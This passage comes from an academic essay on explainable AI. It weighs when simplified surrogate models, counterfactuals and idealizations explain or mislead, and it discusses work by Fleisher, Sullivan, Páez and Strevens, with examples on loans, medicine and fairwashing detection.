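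He also accepts that some cases need more depth. Engineers repairing a malfunction have to know how the system works. A reviewer may also know exactly which correlation led to a recommendation but be unable to judge the recommendation because nobody knows why the correlation exists.

### Explanation and interpretation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that something can be an explanation without producing understanding. Their main example is an 18-layer network that classifies breast tissue by density. A Hempel-style explanation of one classification would list the numbers in the image, the network's structure and all its weights, and then derive the output. Hardly anyone could follow the derivation, but it would still explain the output. In their view, added complexity can make an explanation worse or harder to understand, but it doesn't make it any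 less an explanation.

They use *interpretation* only for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way is to replace an unfamiliar term, so that "variable v" becomes "tissue that appears white on the scan". Another is to narrow the range of inputs the explanation covers. If a network has learned to output the absolute value |x|, someone interested only in positive inputs can use the simpler rule "the output equals the input". A third is to approximate the network with a simpler function, as LIME does.

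Critics of philosophers who build the audience into the definition of explanation argue that understanding requires an explanation but also depends on the person. A radiologist may not understand a derivation that an engineer understands, but the derivation is the same. The critics add that people can explain things they don't yet understand, and that this is part of learning.

This is a reasonable objection to any theory that treats a failure to understand as proof that no explanation was given, but it has less effect on how much detail to give. Erasmus and colleagues count the complete list of weights as an explanation, but they accept that most users would ask for an interpretation of it, and how far to simplify then depends on who is asking. Nyrup and Robinson say that their definition does not settle whether useful information counts as an explanation *of* the system. The two groups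 could agree on exactly what to tell a radiologist while disagreeing about what to call it.

Erasmus and colleagues add that when an interpretation changes both the explanation and the fact it explains, the new version must be suitably related to the original, for example by approximating it. Otherwise, understanding the new version would give no understanding of the original. A radiologist who finds the new version clear cannot tell from that alone whether the two are related in this way.

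### The persuasion objection

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, criticise researchers who present explanations that people find intuitive. A typical example is an image in which a method highlights the parts a person would look at, to suggest that the model uses them too. If researchers adjust their methods until the highlights seem right, they may describe what people expect instead of what the model does. Freiesleben and König think an explanation should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model and should not be designed to make them trust it.

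They also reject the defence that people often invent reasons for their own decisions. A justification offers good reasons for a decision, while an explanation gives the actual reasons. They concede that people often provide only justifications and may not know their actual reasons, but they don't accept this as a reason to allow the same in explanations of machines. This conflicts directly with Zerilli's appeal to human standards.

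A recent project shows how the danger can arise. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why a classifier labels online reviews as fake. The ten people they interviewed judged reviews by cues such as first-hand detail, a coherent story and believable emotion. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for a language model, which produced the explanations. In a comparison with 166 participants, these explanations did better than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

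The comparison used six measures, including mental effort, but none of them tests whether an explanation matches the classifier. Naveed and colleagues note that highlighted words tend to reflect statistical correlations that mean little to users. A text about missing first-hand detail is easier to use, but it could describe how the interviewees detect fakes while the classifier responds to something else. Naveed and colleagues recognise part of this risk, warning that free-form explanations can persuade people too much without giving them meaningful understanding.

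### Understanding as an ability

Defenders of the audience's role can reply that a persuaded reader may not have understood anything. Fleisher reports broad agreement among philosophers that understanding is more than the "aha!" feeling. On the account he adopts, a person who understands why something happened accepts an explanation and can use its information about causal patterns. Páez gives the example of someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming but has never thought about how. This person knows why the planet is warming but does not understand it, because they can't say what would happen if all human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted.

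The ability test works well for the fake-review example. Suppose the explanation attributes a rejection to a lack of first-hand detail, but the classifier responds to word patterns. A reader would expect the review to pass once its author added a personal story. If the classifier still rejects it, the reader's satisfaction with the explanation did not show that they understood the classifier. Experiments can measure the difference between how well people feel they understand a model and how well they can predict it.

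The reply also needs an accuracy condition, and its supporters differ on where that condition applies. Fleisher holds that an explanation contains information about real causal patterns, but he allows deliberate simplifications that are strictly false. He is stricter about the reasons institutions owe people they have refused. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, her low income must have caused the refusal, and she must be able to understand the reason.

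Nyrup and Robinson hold that how accurate an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Suppose an AI system predicts that a coma patient will not recover, and the relatives ask why. Nyrup and Robinson accept that if the relatives believed in astrology, and the *only* purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, then information about the stars would be a good explanation. But they argue that this is almost never the only purpose, and that giving relatives nothing more would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative.

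That answer relies on medical ethics to protect the relatives, because the definition of explanation does not. It is less reassuring when the company that supplies the explanation also chooses its purpose. A lender might mainly want rejected customers to stop complaining, and a comforting story could achieve that. Nyrup and Robinson can say that the lender ought to have a different purpose, and their framework would make the disagreement explicit. But an explanation that passes their test is only as trustworthy as its purpose, so Fleisher's version is a stronger reply to the persuasion objection.

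An explanation that predicts outputs is not always enough either. Zerilli discusses a tool that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in most datasets. An explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading, because the tool never uses it, but he would still find it valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. That is reasonable for someone studying which groups receive high scores. But a lawyer relying on that explanation would wrongly expect the score to change if the client's race were different and everything else stayed the same. To predict the effects of changes, the lawyer needs an explanation that correctly identifies what causes the score.

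Readers usually can't check an explanation against the model themselves. The woman rejected by the lender may receive a clear explanation, repeat it correctly and draw sensible conclusions that are all wrong about the lender's network. To find out whether they are wrong, someone has to compare them with what the network does. The ability reply therefore answers the persuasion objection only if it also requires fidelity, measured on the inferences that the audience needs to make.

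### Setting the question and setting the tolerable error

"The audience should set the level of detail" combines two claims. The first, which even critics of intuitive explanations largely accept, is that the audience sets the question. Freiesleben and König want every method to serve at least one purpose, and they point out that purposes conflict. An explanation meant to help someone get a better result next time should leave out age, because nobody can become younger, but one meant to help the same person contest the decision may need to include age, because it could reveal discrimination. People may also need information they don't request, since an applicant who doesn't suspect discrimination will not ask about it.

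The second claim is that the audience determines how much error is tolerable. This is right if it means that the harm an error does depends on what someone will do with the explanation. The surrogates that matched the lender's decisions for 85% and 95% of applicants both fail to show that the rejected woman could get the loan by lowering her debt, so the more faithful one is no better for her question. This shared error may not matter if she is about to get a pay rise, but it may lose her the loan if she can't earn more but could pay off her debt.

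The claim is wrong if it means that an error becomes acceptable because the audience is satisfied. A loan applicant's satisfaction with an explanation doesn't change what the network would do if she lowered her debt. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (2026), by Nyrup and new co-authors, holds that the quality of an explanation depends both on properties such as faithfulness and on its fit with people's goals, tools and contexts.

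Zerilli's comparison with human reasons doesn't establish how much inaccuracy is acceptable in an explanation either. Nobody has a figure for the accuracy of people's stated reasons, and part of the case for accepting them is that they are so hard to check. A developer can rerun a parole tool a thousand times with one fact changed, which a parole board cannot do with a member's decision, so there is less excuse for leaving errors in the tool's explanations undiscovered.

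The person who receives an explanation may not be the one harmed by its errors. A doctor might accept a rough explanation of the model that predicts recovery of consciousness because the explanation is quick to read and usually right. Nyrup and Robinson note that a prediction of no recovery could lead to the removal of life support, so the doctor's tolerance for error is a poor guide to how much error is acceptable for the patient.

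## When does a simplified model explain, and when does it mislead?

Any surrogate that leaves something out risks being wrong about the target model somewhere, and some critics conclude that surrogates do not explain opaque models at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions because explaining opaque ones could cause catastrophic harm. Her main argument is that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes and disputes this argument.

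Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a similar charge about medicine in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Because a post hoc method only imitates the target model's outputs, the reasons it produces may have no causal connection to the prediction. Doctors who read these reasons gain only "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the system better. Hatherley and colleagues support this worry by citing a finding that post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

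Babic and colleagues recommend a readable model instead in some cases but not others. For a network that detects irregular heartbeats, they would keep the more accurate opaque model and test it in clinical trials, without requiring explanations. For a system that decides which kidney patients get a scarce dialysis machine, they would use a readable model even if it were less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure. They also accept that researchers can use surrogates to generate hypotheses to test.

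### The rationalization objection

Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and gives what he considers its strongest form:

1. A post hoc explanation consists of a model that does not compute the same function as the target model.
2. This explanatory model is imperfectly faithful to the target model.
3. If an explanation has both of these defects, it probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
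4. Therefore, post hoc explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

This conclusion is weaker than the critics' own and therefore harder to refute. It claims only that there is too little understanding to be useful, not that the understanding is fake. Fleisher accepts the first two premises. LIME, for example, fits a short weighted sum to a network that computes something far more complicated, and the sum and the network sometimes disagree. He rejects the third premise because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same two defects.

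### Gases and vampire bats

An *idealization* is a deliberate falsehood in a model that is meant to help understanding. The usual example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Physicists derive the law by pretending that gas molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects for both simplifications. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than 1%. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. The simpler law is still useful because physicists know roughly where it stops working. Fleisher thinks that a student who learns it understands something new about gases, even though the law is strictly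 false.

His other example comes from Potochnik. Vampire bats need to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. It is puzzling that natural selection would favour such generosity. In 1984, Wilkinson modelled the sharing as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of this game, a player always does better by refusing to help, although two players who help each other do better than two who refuse. Over many rounds, bats do better by sharing with those that have shared with them, so the behaviour can spread.

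In this model, bats meet only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. These assumptions are much further from the truth than those of the gas law. Sexual reproduction and chance in small populations affect how a trait spreads, but biologists leave them out because including them would make the long-term benefit of sharing harder to see.

### Fleisher's defence of LIME

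Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods bring the same three benefits as idealizations in science.

The most obvious benefit of a simplified model, such as one produced by LIME, is that a person can calculate it with pen and paper, given enough time, and can read its results from a bar chart or a partly greyed-out photograph.

Idealizations can also signal what doesn't matter. When physicists set the forces between molecules to zero, they tell colleagues that these forces make no important difference under the conditions at hand. LIME similarly gives most features a weight of zero. If it greys out everything except a cat's face, a developer can infer that the rest of the photograph made little difference to the label.

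Lastly, idealizations can focus attention on one causal pattern among many, as the bat model does. LIME mostly tests small changes to the input, so it may rate a feature as unimportant even if drastically changing it would reverse the decision. Fleisher defends this choice because people are more likely to make small changes. A loan applicant would rather know the effect of a slightly higher income than that of an enormous change in her existing loans.

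Fleisher doesn't claim that these benefits prove an explanation is good, since a mistake can also make a model simpler. They count as evidence only if the surrogate also predicts well and has the other marks of a successful scientific model. He concedes that current methods often fall short and that successful uses may be rare at present. LIME and SHAP, a popular method that divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, often differ on which features matter. Fleisher's argument defeats the claim that an unfaithful surrogate can't explain, but it doesn't establish that any particular surrogate does.

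The comparison with flagging is also imperfect, because a physicist who sees the molecular forces set to zero knows that they exist and that a colleague left them out on purpose, while a loan applicant who sees no weight for debt doesn't know what the network does with debt. LIME gives a weight of zero to every feature beyond the K it selects. If K is six, the reader can't tell the seventh most important feature from one with no effect.

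### Sullivan's framework

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem. She wants a way to distinguish successful idealizations from deceptive explanations, and she contrasts the gas law with a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. By her account, the Dutch health institute RIVM built the pollution model in 2021. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms and was later removed. Both models contain a falsehood that makes the calculations easier, so something else must explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

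Sullivan's framework examines five features of an idealization:

1. The purpose is what the idealization is for, such as understanding a decision or learning how to reverse it.
2. The idealization practice is the method for introducing distortions, together with the justification for using that method.
3. The ideals are the values behind the practice, such as simplicity.
4. The rules turn those ideals into tests that an explanation can pass or fail.
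5. The user-facing explanation is what the reader finally sees.

An idealization succeeds if each of its five features meets its own standard and the five fit together. Philosophers of science have paid little attention to the user-facing explanation, because readers of the gas law are usually scientists who know where it is false. Most loan applicants do not know where a surrogate model is false.

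Sullivan applies the framework using *minimalist idealization*, a practice she takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. A *difference-maker* is a factor whose change would have changed the outcome, and minimalist idealization allows modellers to distort only the other factors. Strevens identifies difference-makers by removing factors and checking whether the outcome still follows. The gas law meets this standard because physicists can derive a more exact equation by adding terms for the interactions between molecules, but those terms contribute almost nothing at low pressure. The nitrogen model fails if its purpose is to divide responsibility between roads and farms, because the distance that road nitrogen travels affects the answer.

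Fleisher argues that LIME has the aims of a good idealization. Sullivan replies that he doesn't test whether it achieves them, and she proposes three possible rules for doing so:

- *Map* requires the explanatory model e and the target model b to give the same output for every input x, so e(x) = b(x).
- *Elimination* concerns a single decision. If someone removes any combination Y of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the target model's decision must stay the same, so b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of features.
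- *Prob* requires one of the other rules to hold with a probability above a chosen threshold.

LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the target model in nearly 85% of cases, and LIME often did worse. But the map rule is too strict to separate good surrogates from bad ones. Rao's theorem implies that every surrogate simpler than the target, in Rao's sense, would fail the rule, so the critics would be right by definition. Sullivan adds that even perfect agreement would not reveal which features the target model used.

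The elimination rule is more informative, as the lender with the two-out-of-three rule shows. Suppose the surrogate is "approve if income is sufficient", which treats debt and employment as irrelevant, and "removing" a feature means switching it to its opposite. The lender rejects an applicant who meets none of the criteria, and still rejects her if only her debt or only her employment is switched. If both are switched, the lender approves her, so the explanation fails. A tester who switched one feature at a time would have missed this. With ten supposedly irrelevant features, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

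Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested for elimination. She infers that LIME and SHAP probably do not satisfy it reliably, because researchers have built classifiers that hide their most important feature from both methods, and because small changes to an input can change the explanation. This is good evidence that the methods can fail, but it doesn't show how often they fail on models that weren't designed to hide features from them.

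### Why exact counterfactuals can still mislead

A counterfactual explanation can state exactly what the target model would do, so its defenders say it can't be false. Sullivan still counts it as an idealization because someone has to select one or two changes from many, and the selection implies that the others matter less.

She argues that counterfactuals often fail because people use them for two purposes that need different information. A counterfactual used to understand a decision only has to be right about the model, but one used for *recourse*, meaning advice on how to get a better decision, also has to be right about the world.

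Consider again the woman with a long work history, a low income and high debt. "Had your income been sufficient, the lender would have approved you" is exactly true of the network. But suppose she can earn more only by changing employers. She would then gain sufficient income but lose her long employment, so she would still meet only one criterion and the lender would reject her again. To give sound advice, developers need to know how the features affect each other outside the model. According to Sullivan, most recourse methods do not even try to model these causal relations.

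Good advice to a rejected loan applicant can also mislead her about the decision. Advice on what she could change to get approved leaves out features she can't change, so if the lender rejected her mainly because of her gender, she will get the wrong idea of why. Sullivan accepts such omissions only if the lender makes clear that it is giving advice, not explaining the decision.

### Leaving out factors that matter

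One benefit of idealizations, according to Fleisher, is that they can suppress factors that make a difference to focus attention on a particular pattern. This conflicts with the minimalist rule, which lets modellers distort only factors that make no difference. The bat model breaks the rule because it distorts sexual reproduction and population size, which do make a difference. If biologists learn from the model anyway, the rule can't be the only standard for a good idealization, and LIME can break it and still explain something. Sullivan adopts the rule as a working hypothesis but allows that a method which fails it may succeed under a different practice, if someone justifies that practice.

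The bat model has a justification that many surrogates lack. Biologists use it to answer a specific question, whether sharing can be beneficial in the long run, and its readers know that real bat populations are finite. A surrogate should likewise omit difference-makers only if the omission doesn't change the answer to the reader's question and the reader knows about it.

The right rule then depends on the purpose. Focusing suits an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan, because she can do without features she can't change. But the explanation must not hide a change she could make, and it can hide one and still pass the elimination test. For the woman with long employment, "approve if income is sufficient and debt is low" treats only employment as irrelevant. This explanation passes because the lender would still reject her if her employment became short. But it wrongly implies that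 she must change both her income and her debt.

An auditor looking for discrimination needs the minimalist rule, at least for features such as race and gender. A small weight on gender can decide a borderline case, and an explanation that omits it to focus on income would hide what the auditor is looking for. Developers looking for faults can accept more error, because a developer who follows a wrong lead loses only the time it takes to check it. Sullivan suggests that a probabilistic rule may be enough for them.

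In medicine, an explanation may be meant to improve diagnosis, which researchers can measure directly. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions with accuracy 4.7 percentage points higher when they also saw highlighted areas of the X-ray, meant to show what had influenced the system. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This counters the claim that post hoc explanations have no practical value for doctors. It doesn't establish that the highlighted areas match the network's reasoning, so anyone investigating a misdiagnosis would need other evidence.

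### Páez on toy surrogates

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Páez discusses "toy" surrogates, such as short decision trees and rule lists, that give laypeople an overview of a whole target model. He doubts that they are idealizations in either of two standard senses. Scientists introduce *Galilean* idealizations to make a problem solvable and plan to restore the missing detail when their methods improve. But restoring all the detail to a surrogate would turn it into the model it was meant to explain. *Minimalist* idealizations have to identify the factors that truly make a difference. Developers can usually find many equally accurate surrogates that rely on different features, however, and Páez concludes that there is no ground truth to choose between them.

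This last step goes too far, because equal scores show only that fidelity can't identify the difference-makers, not that the network has none. One surrogate is "approve if income is sufficient and either debt is low or employment is long", and two other versions make low debt or long employment the essential criterion instead. Each of the three is wrong about a different group of applicants. If these groups were the same size, the surrogates would have equal fidelity, yet each would name a different criterion as essential. In fact, none is essential, and anyone who could query the network would discover this by changing the inputs.

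Páez proposes treating toy surrogates as tools and judging them by what people can do with them. They must approximate the target model's performance "to a reasonable degree", and user studies must show that people understand them. His example is a decision tree that researchers extracted from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to explain how the forest predicted the risk of type 2 diabetes. Participants in a user study answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules.

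According to Páez, patients benefit most from this tree because it shows that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking can change their classification. He thinks local methods such as LIME give only piecemeal correlations, whereas people can follow another branch of the tree to see what would have happened. This helps people predict the model's behaviour, but as health advice it has the same problem as counterfactuals, because a change that lowers the predicted risk may not lower the actual risk. Páez acknowledges that the tree does not supply the missing causal knowledge.

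Another of his examples supports Rudin's position. Researchers trained a checklist on 165,000 court cases to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. It used only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, but it performed as well as a random forest with 64 features. The researchers trained the checklist on the cases themselves, so judges could use it instead of the forest and would not need a surrogate.

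### Explanations that hide a biased feature

Companies can also choose a simplification because it hides something. Researchers use the term *fairwashing* for explanations that make a model look fairer than it is. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack on LIME and SHAP that pairs a biased classifier with a detector. LIME and SHAP create artificial variants of an application, many of which do not resemble real ones, so a developer can train the detector to recognise them. Real applicants get the biased decision, while the variants go to a harmless classifier, which is the one the explanation then describes. LIME's fidelity score does not reveal the attack, because LIME calculates it from the same variants.

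A better check compares the explanation with the model's behaviour on real data. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduces AXE, which measures how accurately the features named in an explanation predict the model's outputs. If a model decides by race and the explanation names an irrelevant feature, that feature will predict the outputs poorly. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicates the detector attack and reports that AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. The biased models in that test used only the protected feature, which made the deception relatively easy to detect. It would probably be harder to detect in a model that gives race a small weight among many other features.

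Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two models of bonding with incompatible assumptions. An attack designed for LIME did not fool SHAP, although one designed for SHAP also affected LIME. Sullivan warns that the methods may conflict and that several explanations at once can overwhelm readers, so this approach suits auditors better than applicants.

Counterfactual explanations can conceal bias without containing any false statement. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000, has a temporary job and is refused a loan. She would have been approved if she had earned €28,000 and been a man, or if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been a year older. If the lender has promised to report the explanation with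 the fewest changes, it should give her the first, which mentions gender.

But the lender can look at both explanations first and then claim to prefer the smallest overall change. On the scale Hinns and colleagues use, the explanation without gender has a distance of 1.025 and the one with gender 1.044, so the lender can present its choice as the result of a standard rule.

Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect such selection in census data, using explanations chosen to avoid mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. In one test, the auditor had the full code and a stated rule that explanations should make the fewest changes. The auditor found no explanations that broke the rule in the first 10 cases, and only 8 in the first 100. When the auditor doesn't know the random settings, ordinary variation between runs can hide the selection altogether. They therefore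 put more weight on standardised, reproducible procedures than on detecting abuse afterwards.

Additional detail can also mislead. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted every Black man would fail the bar exam for lawyers and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate. The researchers showed eight of the model's predictions to 83 people. Everyone saw the candidate's profile and some background on the model. One group also saw accuracy statistics, and another saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed the model's rule.

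The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups, and nobody worked out the full rule. The experiment was small and the model was extreme, but one sentence could have explained the model completely and exactly. The researchers added only irrelevant detail, so the result is not evidence against adding relevant detail.

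*Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with driving routes. Fifty people chose a route from a map with travel times, then saw an AI recommendation, typically for a longer route, and chose again. One explanation for the recommendation was a long, truthful but uninformative discussion of topics such as traffic signals. Another compared the recommended route only with slower ones. Each changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. When a bad recommendation came with a plain table of all the routes ranked by speed, people switched only 10.7% of the time. The selective comparison worked by leaving out the better routes, which the table made easy to see.

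It can be hard to tell whether someone intended to deceive. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) describes a grey area between accidental and deliberate deception, in which people know a method's limits but ignore or exploit them. Suppose a lender adopts the surrogate with 95% fidelity in good faith, then learns that it hides a route to approval from 200 rejected applicants. If the lender keeps using it because its simple explanation reduces complaints, the lender is now knowingly misleading those applicants, even though the surrogate and its fidelity score haven't changed.

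## How much detail does a scientific explanation need?

Fleisher and Sullivan judge explanations of machine learning models by comparing them with scientific ones, but philosophers disagree about how much detail a scientific explanation should contain. If physics could in principle describe every event, an economist who explained a recession by a rise in interest rates would leave out nearly everything that happened. Kinney (2018), in *Getting the Details Just Right*, points out that every science except fundamental physics therefore needs to explain why less detail can be better. Following the philosopher Brian Weatherson, he calls this the "Goldilocks problem".

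Some philosophers think extra detail never makes an explanation worse. Elliott Sober, for example, argues that an explanation with added lower-level detail at worst "explains too much" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*). However, Robertson and Wilson (2024) say in *Levels of Explanation* that most philosophers of explanation now accept that the best explanations need not come from the fundamental level. A lightning strike and a changing climate can both explain the same bushfire, and a complete understanding of the fire includes both. Robertson and Wilson also warn that a coarser description is not automatically useful, since dropping the decimal places from a set of measurements teaches us nothing new about the system.

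### Details that are relevant to the question

The argument about detail has been especially heated among philosophers who study *mechanisms*, which are organised parts that produce an effect together. A clinical trial can show that a drug cures people without showing how. A mechanistic explanation would describe the steps between taking the drug and being cured.

The standard test case is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The model attributes the pulse to channels in the cell's membrane that open and close, but it doesn't specify the molecular processes that make them do so, so the philosopher Carl Craver called it a "mechanism sketch". Kohar, in *Mechanistic explanatory texts*, quotes Arnon Levy's objection that this label leaves no room for models whose makers left out structure on purpose. According to the Stanford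 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver replies that he never held that more detail is always better. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to shorten it.

Craver and David Kaplan developed this answer in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). They argue that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on exactly what someone wants explained. They specify the phenomenon as a contrast, P rather than P′. An account of the mechanism is complete when it includes all the factors relevant to that contrast and no others. They call this "Salmon-completeness", after the philosopher Wesley Salmon.

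The same model can be complete for one question and a sketch for another. Suppose a biologist asks why the voltage across the membrane rises and then falls. It does so because sodium channels open quickly and then shut, while potassium channels open more slowly. If any channels with this timing would produce the same pulse, their molecular structure is irrelevant to the question. It becomes relevant when the biologist asks why the potassium channels open more slowly.

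This definition specifies what to include, but not how to find out what is relevant. It may also let explanations include ever smaller parts. If a channel is relevant to the pulse, its parts seem relevant too, and so do the atoms in those parts. To stop at the channel, the biologist has to show that the smaller parts could have been different without affecting the contrast. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists in general face a related problem, because an enormous range of models satisfies their core conditions for any given phenomenon.

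She has a similar objection to James Woodward's view that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she and Brad Weslake argue that this standard always favours the lowest level, because that level answers the most such questions. The complete list of a network's weights would certainly answer more of them than any surrogate. But a loan applicant who wants to know about her income and debt gains nothing from the other answers, so the number of answers is a poor guide unless we count only those to questions someone is asking.

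### Breaking a jar with a cannonball

Michael Strevens, whose "minimalist" rule Sullivan applied to LIME, offers a procedure for finding the relevant details. In Strevens (2007), *Mackie Remixed*, he adapts it from the philosopher John Mackie. One of his examples is a cannonball that someone throws at a jar, breaking it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect true conditions that together entail that the jar broke. They include the ball's weight of 2 kg, the speed and direction of the throw, the position of the jar, the pull of gravity, the absence of obstacles and the laws of physics.
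2. Remove one condition and check whether the others still entail the breakage. Removing a condition means saying nothing about it, which is different from supposing that it is false. If the description says nothing about gravity, gravity might be so strong that the ball hits the ground at once, so gravity has to stay. The slight gravitational pull of a heavy bystander can go.
3. Loosen the conditions that remain. The description must mention the ball's weight, because a 2 g ball would not break the jar. But "exactly 2 kg" can become "between 1 and 10 kg", where the upper limit is there because the thrower could not lift a heavier ball.
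4. Keep whatever is left. The ball's exact weight made no difference to the breakage, but its approximate weight did.

Which influences count as difference-makers depends on how we describe the event. The bystander's pull slightly affects the path of each fragment, so it makes a difference if we are explaining the exact flight of every fragment, as does almost every other physical influence in the area. Most of these influences make no difference if we are explaining only why the jar broke.

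If logical entailment were the only requirement, irrelevant factors could count as causes. Suppose the bystander sneezed earlier. Someone could replace the condition "the ball was thrown" with two others: "the bystander sneezed" and "either the bystander did not sneeze or the ball was thrown". Together these entail the throw, and neither can be removed, so the sneeze would count as a cause of the breakage. Strevens prevents this by requiring each step of the entailment to follow a real causal process.

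He needs the same requirement for factors that predict an event perfectly without causing it. In another of his examples, a sultan has horns sounded at the same moment on both sides of the Bosphorus, and the soldiers on each side assemble when they hear their own horn. The European horn predicts when the soldiers on the Asian side will assemble, but it doesn't cause them to, because they can't hear it. Someone who reads the explanation in Zerilli's example, which explains reoffending scores by race, as causal would also be mistaking a predictor for a cause.

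The procedure works well on the example of the lender with the two-out-of-three rule. For the woman with long employment, a low income and high debt, it leaves out her employment, because failing the other two criteria was enough for a rejection. It keeps her low income and high debt, but replaces the figure of €18,000 with "below the lender's threshold". It also replaces the network's billions of weights with "any network that applies this rule". The resulting explanation is short and exact, although the lender would still have to add that fixing either problem would be enough for approval.

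An applicant who fails all three criteria is a harder case. Any two of her failures entail the rejection, so the procedure can end with any of three pairs. The obvious remedy is to replace the specific pair with "she failed at least two criteria", but Strevens cannot allow every "either–or" of this kind. "Either a rock or a sonic boom struck the window" could entail that the window broke, but it combines two unrelated processes. In his 2008 book *Depth*, he therefore requires *cohesion*, which means that the different ways of satisfying an explanation must be close to each other in their underlying physics. For a network, the natural counterpart would be that it handles all three pairs of failures in the same way. Somebody would have to look inside the network to check this, because its outputs can't show it.

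Critics find cohesion hard to define precisely. Hall, in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, sees problems with both cohesion and causal entailment. Potochnik's objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, concerns the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how predator and prey numbers rise and fall. Biologists apply them to many kinds of animals, though lions hunting zebras have little in common physically with spiders catching flies. Strevens replies that scientists can put part of a causal story into a "framework", which they presuppose without explaining. For example, a biologist may assume that predators catch prey without explaining how. Strevens still regards such an explanation as less deep than one that fills in the missing part.

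The review of *Depth* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises a more practical objection. In Strevens's full account, the best explanation is the one with the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy, but he does not say how to measure these or how much of one is worth giving up for another. LIME's formula has the same gap. The gap matters when a surrogate can be made shorter only by getting some decisions wrong, but not in the jar example, where the loosened description still entails the breakage and loses no accuracy.

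### Different systems that behave alike

Strevens keeps only the difference-makers. Batterman and Rice (2014) think, in *Minimal Model Explanations*, that some models explain in another way. These *minimal models* need not share particular features with real systems to explain their behaviour, because scientists can show why the details that distinguish those systems are irrelevant to it.

In physics, for example, a heated magnet loses its magnetism at a critical temperature, T_c, and a fluid has a critical point at which the difference between liquid and vapour disappears. In magnets whose atoms can point only up or down, the magnetisation shrinks near T_c roughly as (T_c − T)^0.33, where T is the temperature. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour shrinks with the same exponent, although magnets and fluids are made of very different things.

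Physicists explain this with *renormalization*. They average over small regions of the material, rescale the result and repeat. Most of the differences between a fluid and a magnet disappear in the process, but the number of spatial dimensions and certain symmetries still matter. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* uses the term "universality class" for a set of systems that behave similarly despite sometimes drastic physical differences. A very crude model can stand in for a real fluid if both belong to the same class. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* concludes that a model can explain without accurately representing the difference-makers, which contradicts Strevens.

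The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. The shared dimensions and symmetries themselves make a difference, so a defender of Strevens could say that renormalization carries out his removal step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this reading but notes that Strevens requires cohesion, while renormalization gives a single explanation for systems with very different fundamental physics.

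On either reading, the physicist can use renormalization to explain why the omitted details do not matter, while a LIME user has no such explanation. LIME's limit of K features may reflect only how many words fit on the screen. To defend a crude surrogate as a minimal model, a developer has to show that networks that differ in the omitted details would still behave the same way.

### Where the inquirer's interests enter

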